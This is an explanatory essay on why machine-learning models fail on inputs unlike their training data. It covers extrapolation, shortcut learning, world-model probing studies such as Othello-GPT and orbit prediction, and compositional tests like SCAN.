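# Why machine-learning models fail on tasks unlike their training data, and whether the limit is fundamental

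## What does it mean for a task to lie outside a model's training data?

Machine learning means building a computer program by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The resulting program, called a model, may sort photographs, choose chess moves or continue a piece of text. Models often do very well on cases that resemble their examples and much worse when the inputs, the rules or the task change. Researchers call the ability to cope with such changes out-of-distribution generalisation, and they disagree about why it is hard and whether current methods can ever fully achieve it. In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, listed the lack of this ability among the field's main weaknesses. They wrote that the best systems of the time tended to do worse in practical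 use than in the lab. Models have improved a great deal since then, and researchers dispute how much of the weakness remains. Much of that dispute is about what "outside the training data" means.

### How training works, and what a test can promise

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, its weights. Numbers go in (the brightness of each pixel, say, or a code for the piece on each square of a chessboard) and other numbers come out. At the start the weights are random and the output is junk. Training then repeats a simple loop. The network produces outputs for some examples whose right answers the engineers already have. A formula, the loss, measures how far each output falls from the right answer. An algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, then nudges every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Written out, training looks for weights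 that make

(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

as small as possible, where f is the network, each x is an input and each y is the answer that belongs to it.

Only the n examples on the list appear in that formula, so a network could in principle get a perfect score by storing the n answers and be useless for anything else. Engineers therefore hold some examples back, called the test set, and check the finished network on those. If the test examples are fresh and come from the same source as the training examples, this check gives a very good estimate of the true error rate, even if nobody understands how the network works inside. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that with m test examples, the standard deviation of the measured error rate is at most √(0.25/m), so 10,000 examples are enough to estimate the true error rate to within one percentage point with about 95% confidence.

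The guarantee covers only new cases drawn from the training distribution, which is the range of cases, with their frequencies, that the training examples came from. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton call it unrealistic to assume that new cases will come from the same distribution, partly because people and machines keep changing the world by acting in it.

*Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A model could separate the two groups almost perfectly, and held-back samples from the same groups would have confirmed the result. But the groups also differed in age, diet, hormone levels and much else, and a model that had only learned to detect age (known as a shortcut)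 would be useless in a clinic.

No training method can overcome this without some assumption about how the old conditions relate to the new ones. Suppose, as the textbook does, that a model tells cats from dogs, and that from tomorrow every "cat" counts as a "dog" and vice versa. The pictures are the same as before, so no method can detect the change from them, and every answer that used to be right is now wrong.

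### Four kinds of novelty

People use "outside the training data" to describe very different situations. Chess is useful for distinguishing them because its rules are exact and software can check every move.

A task can lie outside a model's training data because its inputs are unusual, even if the rules and the goal stay the same. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) created unusual chess positions by placing both kings and up to ten random pieces per side on random squares, then keeping only the legal positions. Human games almost never reach such positions.

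A task can also lie outside the training data because it combines familiar parts in a new way. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a chess network on positions from real games after removing every board with, for example, three white queens. Such positions are legal, since a pawn that reaches the far side can become a queen, but the network had only practised with fewer white queens. Researchers call the ability to handle such cases compositional generalisation. The line between new combinations and unusual inputs is blurry, because a random scatter of pieces is also a new combination of familiar pieces. The difference is mostly in what the tester set out to vary.

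A rule change is different because it changes the right answer to an old input. Suppose a chess game begins from the usual starting position, but whoever delivers checkmate loses. Moves that used to win the game now lose it, even though the boards are as familiar as before. A network whose only input is the board cannot adapt, since nothing on the board records the new objective. A language model (a network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and reason) can at least take a sentence explaining the new rule as input.

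In Horde, the chess variant that Mészáros and colleagues used, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. Both the look of the board and Black's goal change, so we can't tell from a bad result alone which change caused it.

Finally, the task may be wholly new, as when someone asks a chess network for a move in Go. The network in the three-queens experiment takes a written description of a chessboard and assigns a probability to each possible chess move, so it cannot express a move in Go. A language model can receive the rules of Go, or of a game that someone invented this morning, and reply in words. Whether it can play such a game well is an open question, and the answer depends largely on how far the model can adapt while in use.

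Statisticians use the term covariate shift when the frequencies of the inputs change but the right answer to each input does not, which covers strange positions and new combinations. Concept shift is a change in the rule alone, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines as a change in the labelling while the inputs keep their distribution. Neither term fits a wholly new task, because both apply only when the inputs and the possible answers are the same sort of thing before and after.

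### Interpolation and extrapolation

A common claim is that neural networks can interpolate but cannot extrapolate. If each input is a single number and the training examples are at 0 and 1, predicting the output at 0.5 is interpolation and predicting it at 3 is extrapolation. For inputs with more numbers, the usual definition relies on the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. For pins on a board, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Predicting the output for a new input is interpolation if the input is inside the hull or on its edge, and extrapolation if it is outside.

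Under this definition, almost any new case could count as outside the training data. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that once inputs have more than about 100 dimensions, a new case almost never falls inside the hull, even when it comes from the same source as the examples. A point lies outside if it is even slightly more extreme than every example in one direction, and high-dimensional spaces have a great many directions. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the number of examples needed for new points to fall inside the hull is around 2^(d/2)/d. At d = 100 that is roughly 11 trillion examples, and even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

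If extrapolation means handling cases outside the convex hull of the training data (the set of all weighted averages of the training examples), then image classifiers extrapolate routinely and do it well, so the common claim that models cannot extrapolate is wrong as it stands. How far outside the hull a case lies probably matters more than whether it is outside. According to *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021), every test picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, lies outside the hull of the training pictures, but not very far outside.

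Extrapolation also differs from being out-of-distribution (OOD), which means that the training distribution would rarely or never produce the case. The CIFAR-10 test pictures lie outside the convex hull of the training data, yet they are ordinary examples of the distribution. A case can also be OOD without requiring extrapolation. If a model is trained on numbers from −1 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1, predicting its output at 0 is interpolation, even though the training distribution would never produce 0.

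### A worked example: fitting x² with straight lines

Suppose the task is to square a number, y = x², and all the training examples have x between −1 and 1. The network consists of ReLU units, a common component. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, x), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Its graph is two straight pieces with a corner between them. The sum of many such units, with their corners in different places, is a line with many bends.

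With enough bends, a chain of short straight pieces follows the curve closely. Twenty equal pieces with their ends on the curve stay within 0.0025 of it. On a test set of new numbers between −1 and 1, this network would look almost perfect.

Suppose the model is now asked about x = 3. No training examples in that region make its line bend upwards, so we will assume it continues along the tangent to x² at x = 1. The slope there is 2, so the tangent is y = 2x − 1.

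| x | Network on the tangent, 2x − 1 | True value, x² | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 19 | 100 | 81 |

The error is exactly (x − 1)², so it grows without limit. A real network would not follow the tangent exactly. For instance, the last of the twenty pieces above has a slope of 1.9, so it would give 4.8 at x = 3 instead of the tangent's 5.

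A finite ReLU network's graph has finitely many bends, so it is a straight line after the last one. That alone would allow a last bend at x = 50. But a theorem shows that ReLU networks trained by gradient descent quickly approach a straight line in any direction away from the origin, once they are beyond the training data. The proof applies to plain networks with one hidden layer, so wide that their training follows a simplified mathematical description. It does not cover language models, which contain other kinds of components.

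The theorem implies that such a network will extrapolate most curved relationships poorly, but it can continue a straight-line relationship correctly if the training examples point in enough different directions. A quadratic formula fitted to the same examples, instead of a ReLU network, would give 9 at x = 3. Between −1 and 1 the network's bent line and the parabola fit almost equally well, so the data barely favour one over the other. The choice depends on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in preference among rules that fit the data equally well. The quadratic formula has no general advantage, because it would be the one to fail if the true curve straightened out after x = 1.

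### Why "outside" is hard to establish for language models

In the x² example, it is easy to see where the data stop. The boundary is nearly as clear in the three-queens experiment, because Mészáros and colleagues controlled the training set. They removed about 2.5 million of 528 million boards, which left certain positions with a probability of exactly zero.

For most leading language models, nobody outside the company can tell exactly which tasks lie outside the training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the two years are not directly comparable because the index changed some of its questions and added companies. Training data were among the topics that companies disclosed least, and none of the 13 adequately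 disclosed how much its training data overlap with the tests it reports.

Even when a model's training data are public, it can be hard to tell whether a task lies outside them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for contamination, meaning test questions or close variants of them. They looked in particular for items that pose the same problem in different words. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The MBPP figure is less surprising given that one of its exercises is to flatten a nested list, which any large collection of code will contain. More worryingly, no single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates,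 because such filters mostly look for matching strings of text.

The same researchers then trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. So training on similar questions from the same set can make a question easier for a model, even if that question doesn't appear in the training data in any wording.

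A test that lies outside the training data of older image models can fall within that of newer ones. For years researchers used sketches and paintings to test models trained on photographs. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web, did strikingly well on these tests. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found at least 16 million sketches, paintings and similar renditions in a web collection of 200 million images of the kind used to train CLIP. When trained only on natural images, CLIP did noticeably worse on renditions.

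Building a small model from scratch makes it easier to know what lies outside its training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a language model letter by letter on machine-written children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then put typos into its input, one per word. The typos were therefore almost certainly new to the model. However, a small model may behave quite differently from a large one.

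Pleiss and colleagues wanted to test large models, including GPT-5, so they estimated how familiar chess positions were without access to the training data. They classed a position as familiar if it appeared at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, as near if it arose from twenty random half-moves and was not in the database, and as far if its pieces were scattered at random. The ranking is plausible, but it remains an inference. Chess books and websites contain many composed problems with bizarre positions, and outsiders cannot check how many of them were in GPT-5's training data.

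## Does fitting numbers to numbers rule out understanding?

Some critics argue that machine-learning models fail on unfamiliar tasks because of training itself. Engineers adjust a model's weights until its output numbers match the right ones, and a model made this way, they say, can reproduce patterns in its data but cannot understand what produced them.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for mathematical work on cause and effect, gave this view its best-known wording. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), Pearl was impressed that "so many problems could be solved by pure curve fitting", but doubted that people could communicate meaningfully with a machine that lacks their intuitions about cause and effect. In an interview with Amstat News (2023), Pearl discussed a puzzle about a firing squad. ChatGPT had sensibly answered that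 the prisoner would have died even if the first soldier had not fired, because a second soldier would have fired on the captain's signal. Pearl said that ChatGPT still had no causal model of its own, so a user who asked about inoculations, a problem with the same causal structure, would have to start from scratch.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the late 1990s that neural networks generalise only within the space their training examples cover. In his standard example, a network learns to copy binary numbers from examples that are all even and so end in 0. Given an odd number, it copies every digit except the last, which it outputs as 0. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, described deep learning in 2017 as a chain of smooth geometric transformations from one space of numbers to another. On that account, a network handles cases close to its examples, in effect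 by interpolating between them, and fails on cases unlike any of them.

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on form (for a language model, strings of text) cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns, and eventually starts replying in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but when the other speaker meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

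The octopus has a brain but fails because it has no contact with the islands, so the argument is not really about numbers. It applies to systems trained only to predict strings, whereas many current models also learn from images and from feedback on whether their answers work. Its practical prediction also now looks wrong, because current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller can reply that ordinary text contains far more about bears than two islanders' small talk does, and that a useful answer does not show that the system means anything by it.

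### Three separate claims

These arguments tend to conflate three claims: that training is curve fitting, that a model trained this way has no understanding, and that such a model will not transfer what it learned to new situations.

Training is curve fitting in the sense that an algorithm adjusts weights to lower a loss. But knowing how training found a function doesn't tell you what the function computes. In the earlier x² example, the fitted quadratic is also the rule for squaring. A person chose that quadratic form in advance, so the more interesting cases are those where a network found the rule without anyone supplying it.

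Whether a model contains understanding is harder to test, because people mean different things by the word. Researchers who study models' internals usually ask whether a model has a world model, an internal representation of how a domain works that can be used to predict the results of an action. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats understanding as having such a model. Bender and Koller's definition instead concerns a speaker's intentions, which have nothing to do with a representation of a game board. The experiments below are therefore much more relevant to Pearl's version of the claim than to theirs.

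### A network that learned to add on a clock face

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the full algorithm inside small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The task was modular addition, or addition on a clock face. The network had one layer, and the clock had 113 numbers, 0 to 112 (*A Toy Model of Universality*, 2023). On that clock, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is one full turn of 113 plus 37.

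The network's method uses trigonometry. It first turns each number into an angle, so that 100 becomes 100/113 of a full turn, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. It then combines the two angles x and y using the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

which amounts to turning the clock hand twice. Finally, for each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), where a and b are the two inputs and w sets how far the hand turns per number. This cosine is exactly 1 when c is the right answer and smaller otherwise.

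With only one slow hand, the right answer would score barely higher than its neighbours. If w is 2π/113, the correct answer 37 scores 1 and 38 scores 0.998. The network therefore uses several hands that turn at different speeds. With a hand 28 times as fast, 38 would score only about 0.01. That hand would give 41 almost the same score as 37, but hands at other speeds can separate those two. When the network adds up the scores, the waves reinforce each other only at the right answer.

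Nanda and colleagues also followed how this algorithm emerged. The network first memorised its training examples, then gradually developed the trigonometric mechanism alongside the memorised answers. In the last phase, training removed the memorised answers. If we measure only accuracy on new examples, we see a sudden jump long after the network has mastered the old ones. Researchers call this effect grokking. Curve fitting therefore produced first a lookup table and later the actual rule in the same network. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) presents weights, derived by hand, that solve the problem in an even simpler network, which confirms that weights can express such a rule.

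The result refutes the idea that fitting can never yield the true rule, but it is much weaker evidence that a learned rule transfers to new tasks. The network has an input for each number from 0 to 112, so it cannot take 113 as an input. If the clock had 97 numbers instead of 113, many of the network's answers would be wrong, and its input would not indicate the change.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

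In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the player's colour, so one move can change many squares. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to continue lists of legal moves. The best-studied version of this network, Othello-GPT, has about 25 million weights and learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input gives only the square of each move, and nobody programmed in the rules or showed it a board.

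The model's moves are almost always legal. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran the model on 1,000 random games and found it predicted a legal next move in 58,958 of 58,992 positions. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, used a stricter measure, the total probability the model gives to illegal moves, and found that this total grows during the game to about 7% by move 58.

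To test whether the network tracks the board, researchers use probes, which are small classifiers that take the numbers from the network's middle layers and predict, say, whether a given square is black, white or empty. Li and colleagues' best probes recovered most of the board, but they were themselves small neural networks, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such a probe might compute the board on its own instead of finding it in the network. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg reduced this worry in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They found that Othello-GPT encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is. With those labels, a probe that only takes weighted sums can read the board.

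Garg checked how much of the probes' accuracy could come from the list of moves alone. If you record who placed each disc and ignore all flips, you can predict about 80% of squares correctly. A weighted-sum probe for black and white gets only 74%, so its score is no evidence that the network works out flips. With the labels "mine" and "yours", ignoring flips predicts 81% of squares and the probe predicts 99%, which is strong evidence that the network does work out flips.

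A network might still contain a readable board and make no use of it. Li and colleagues tested this by editing the network's internal numbers so that the probe would read a different board, for example one with a disc flipped, while the list of moves stayed the same. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. With Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg's encoding, the edit is one addition,

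h → h + γw

where h is the network's internal activity, w is the direction that the probe associates with the new state of the square, and γ is the strength of the edit. According to *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), the edits also worked in experiments with boards that ordinary play cannot reach. This is hard to explain if the network only recalls which moves tend to follow which.

*MetaOthello* (2026) extended the test to networks trained on a mixture of Othello and variants with different rules. Using a probe fitted to the classic game, researchers could edit the network's internal board in one variant about as accurately as with a probe fitted to that variant. So the network seems to store the board the same way under both sets of rules. But it was trained on both, so the result doesn't show what would happen under a third.

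The AI researcher Andrew Ng took the Othello work as evidence that language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand. *Map Users and Mapmakers* argues that the edits show only that the model learned a representation of the board and uses it to make predictions, not that it can form new representations when the situation calls for them. That seems right, and an unfamiliar task would often require forming new ones.

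### Good routes from an incoherent map

A model that makes legal moves in a game may not be keeping track of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

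They then built a more realistic case from taxi trips in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example was a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "east, north". One network learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes on maps with distances randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering. On new trips, the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time. Nearly all the turns the three networks proposed were valid, and a probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

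The networks did badly on a test of whether their maps were coherent. Two trips that reach the same intersection by different roads and have the same destination should have the same valid continuations. The shortest-route network met this standard in only 10% of cases, the traffic network in 5% and the random-wandering network in 50%. A map reconstructed from the networks' directions needed streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets.

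They also forced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with other valid turns. They did the same in Othello, comparing the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games with one that Li and colleagues trained on championship games. The table gives the share of trips or games that stayed valid to the end.

| Training examples | No detours | 1% of moves replaced | 10% replaced | 50% replaced |
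|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Taxi, shortest routes with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Taxi, random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Othello, championship games | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
| Othello, random games | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

The streets and the rules of Othello stayed the same, so these failures come from unusual inputs. The shortest-route network's training data had no examples of reaching a destination after a wrong turn, whereas random wandering consists largely of turns that a sensible driver would not take. The random-wandering network was also larger and had far more data, 91 million trips against 2.9 million. But the traffic network was as large as the random-wandering one and had 31 million trips, and it did even worse on detours than the shortest-route network. The variety of the training examples therefore seems to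 matter a lot, not just their number.

The results in the table also limit what we can conclude from the Othello-GPT findings. The network that handled detours was trained on random games. The network trained on championship games also made legal moves, but almost never treated two openings that lead to the same board as equivalent. A transformer trained on game records can learn a coherent model of the board or fail to, depending on which games are in its training data.

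The network's design also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a follow-up on the Manhattan maps, found that making transformers deeper improved results substantially, while making them wider barely helped. Unlike the 2024 evaluation, its evaluation did not require planning over longer distances than the training trips, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly.

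### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts planets' positions has learned the law governing their motion. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a star and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems it had not seen.

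Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network a little further to output this force, giving it the true value for a small share of positions in our solar system. Its predictions for the other positions were poor. They then trained it to output the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used software to search for a formula that matched its answers. On five samples of systems, the software found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the same test was run on a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the software recovered Newton's law every time.

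They also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at 10 of them, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, although the models had certainly seen Newton's law in text. But the prompt did not label the numbers as forces, and much stronger models have appeared since.

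The same researchers found mixed results in Othello. They gave boards arbitrary labels, trained networks briefly on a few examples, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to different lists of moves that led to the same board. The transformer with Othello training scored 0.70 out of 1, no better than the 0.71 of a transformer without it. Networks trained on Othello also tended to give the same label to different boards that allow the same next moves, which suggests that they relied on legal moves more than on the full board. But when the task was to say which colour had more discs, the Othello-trained transformer got 96% right, against 75% for the one without that training, so its training did transfer to a new task even if what it had learned about the board was incomplete.

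In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network had missed Newton's law. One reason was that Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol. The network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could hardly compute a force that depends on them. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from compounding.

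They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100, a probe could read the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the pattern reversed, and the force came out at about 0.999. This fits Newton's laws, under which two recent positions are enough to work out the next one over a short interval. Fitting an ellipse, as Kepler did decades before Newton explained the orbits, takes a longer record.

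Both networks learned by fitting numbers to numbers, and changing how much of the orbital record they received was enough to shift them from one kind of account to the other. The network with the longer record also predicted orbits more accurately, so training for accurate predictions did not favor the Newtonian account. One limit of the result is that Liu and colleagues' planets all orbit a star of the same mass, so the force depends only on position, whereas Vafa and colleagues' network also had to infer masses. Liu and colleagues also only speculate that a force-based network would cope better with truly new situations.

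### Two meanings of extrapolation

Balestriero and colleagues argue that nearly every new photograph falls outside the convex hull of the training examples, which seems to directly refute Chollet's account.

One can reply that Marcus and Chollet mean something else by extrapolation. A case can lie between the training examples in an ordinary sense and still be outside their hull. If the training examples are points on a circle, the straight line between two neighbouring points is in the hull but the arc between them is outside, so any new point on the circle counts as extrapolation by the hull definition. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes the same observation about data that lie on a curved boundary. If photographs occupy a curved surface within the space of all possible images, a network could interpolate along that surface while extrapolating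 by that definition.

The definition also stops being informative when there are more dimensions than examples, because, as *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out, the test then gives the same answer for nearly everything. Balestriero and colleagues similarly conclude that their results cast doubt on this definition as a guide to how well a model will generalise. They refute the claim that networks succeed by staying inside the hull, but they don't show that networks can do what Marcus says they can't.

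A new photograph is usually outside the hull in directions along which the training photographs already vary. In Marcus's binary-number example, by contrast, an odd number is outside because its last digit has a value that never appeared in training, so the training examples contain no information about what to do with it.

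## Why do models that fit their data fail when conditions change?

In Marcus's binary-number example, two rules fit the training data perfectly: copy every digit, or copy every digit but the last and then write 0. Many failures under new conditions happen because several rules fit the data and the model learns one that stops working. The usual check on held-back examples can't reveal the problem, because all of those rules pass it.

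### Many rules fit the same data

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many examples of such shortcuts. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a network can do well by detecting grass, but it then fails to recognise a cow on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital from cues such as a metal token in the scan, and to predict pneumonia from how common it was at that hospital.

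A small calculation shows how training can leave the choice of rule open. Suppose every training photo shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand, and the model receives two numbers for each photo. "Shape" is +1 for a cow's outline and −1 for a camel's. "Ground" is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The model computes

score = a × shape + b × ground

and answers "cow" if the score is positive. In every training photo the two numbers are equal, so only the sum a + b matters. A model with a = 4 and b = 0 looks only at the animal, a model with a = 0 and b = 4 looks only at the ground, and both fit the data equally well. For a cow on sand the score is a − b, and no training photo says anything about that difference.

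With gradient descent, the final split between a and b depends on the starting weights. Since the two inputs are always equal, each step changes a and b by the same amount, so a − b keeps its starting value. The starting weights are random, so the final split is too. The two training runs below use the same photos and differ only in their starting weights.

| | Weights at the start | Weights after training | Score for a cow on grass | Score for a cow on sand |
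|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | a = 0.3, b = −0.1 | a = 2.3, b = 1.9 | 4.2 (cow) | 0.4 (cow) |
| Run 2 | a = −0.2, b = 0.4 | a = 1.8, b = 2.4 | 4.2 (cow) | −0.6 (camel) |

In real photographs, one clue is often easier to pick up than the other. Grass can fill most of the picture, while a cow's outline changes with every pose and angle. We can imitate this by changing the values of "ground" from +1 and −1 to +3 and −3. Each step of gradient descent then moves b three times as far as a. Starting from weights close to zero, training might end near a = 1 and b = 3, which gives a cow on grass a score of 10 and a cow on sand a score of −8. In almost every run, the model now learns the shortcut. This preference is an inductive bias, because both rules still fit the data.

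The network's design also affects which rule it learns. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. It learned the positions instead of the shapes, so its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. A convolutional network, which checks for the same patterns in every part of a picture, could not have taken this shortcut. More such pictures would not have helped the simple network, because each one would fit both the position rule and the shape rule.

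In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-back data but behave differently elsewhere. Arbitrary choices such as the random starting weights then decide the outcome, as in the table. They repeatedly trained working systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and predictions from health records, changing only details that should not matter, such as the seed that fixes the random choices. In every application, the resulting models scored about the same on ordinary held-back data but differed on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular weakness.

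Models trained in the same way can fail in different ways, which is important evidence that a mismatch between the training data and the world is not the only problem. If it were, they should all fail in the same way.

Sometimes, though, a shortcut is the best rule for the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the spots they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show, in which case the most accurate model for those photographs has to use the ink. Retraining the network with a different random seed won't make it ignore the ink, so someone has to change the photographs.

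Animals also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly.

These two papers date from 2020, and their examples are mostly specialised models of that period. Much broader training data includes cows on beaches, which removes that shortcut. CLIP's good results on sketches depended heavily on the sketches in its training data, which suggests that newer models often improve this way. Wider data can only rule out a shortcut if it includes cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

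### New combinations of familiar parts

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are poor models of the mind because they only learn associations. They said human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who understands "run", "jump" and "run twice" also understands "jump twice" without needing an example.

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned this challenge into a test called SCAN. A network receives a command such as "jump around right" and has to output the matching actions, here a right turn followed by a jump, repeated four times. The language has 13 words, 6 actions and 20,910 possible commands. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and were the standard choice for machine translation at the time. They varied how the test commands differed from the training commands.

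| Test commands | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" only by itself | 1.2% |

The random test commands were also new, so the networks could handle some new combinations. But the parts of those commands had appeared in many similar combinations during training.

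The gap between "turn left" and "jump" arose because the action of turning left also occurred in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had plenty of practice in using it. The jumping action occurred only in the answer to the single word "jump". Lake and Baroni found that the network's internal numbers for "run" were close to those for "look" and "walk", while its numbers for "jump" were not close to those for any other command.

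We can see this as another case where the data fit several rules. The training commands don't show that "jump" belongs with "walk" and "run". Lake and Baroni accepted that this might make the test too opaque for a network, so they added some combined commands with "jump" to the training data. Accuracy was 38.3% with 8 of these commands, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. The network learned gradually, not all at once as we would expect from someone who had grasped a rule. One network interpreted "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left".

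*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a response to Lake and Baroni, argued that the SCAN test does not necessarily measure strong generalisation, so a good score on it would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn.

In 2023, Lake and Baroni tried one of the remedies they had suggested earlier, which was to train a network on many small learning problems with similar rules. The new network was trained on a long series of tiny invented languages. Words changed meaning from one language to the next, so memorising the meanings was useless. The network learned to work out the meanings from a few examples and combine them, and it did about as well as human volunteers on problems of this kind. This is strong evidence against the claim that neural networks cannot be systematic. But the network still failed on SCAN commands that required longer answers than any in its training.

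The 2017 scores are now mainly of historical interest. They come from small networks trained only on SCAN, whereas a current language model has been trained on thousands of verbs in many kinds of sentences and can easily interpret "dax twice" once told what "dax" means. A high SCAN score from such a model would be weak evidence that it can generalize, because the commands and their answers have been public for years and may have been in its training data.

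### Problems longer than the training examples

A model that has learned the right procedure can still fail on longer problems, because each step is another chance to make an error. If it gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and n = 100, that is about 0.37, so a model that is 99% reliable on each step will usually fail a 100-step task.

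Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this formula around to ask how long a task can be before the success rate drops to s. The answer is

H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of one half on the whole task, a per-step accuracy of 99% allows 69 steps, 99.9% allows about 690, and 99.99% allows about 6,900. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times longer.

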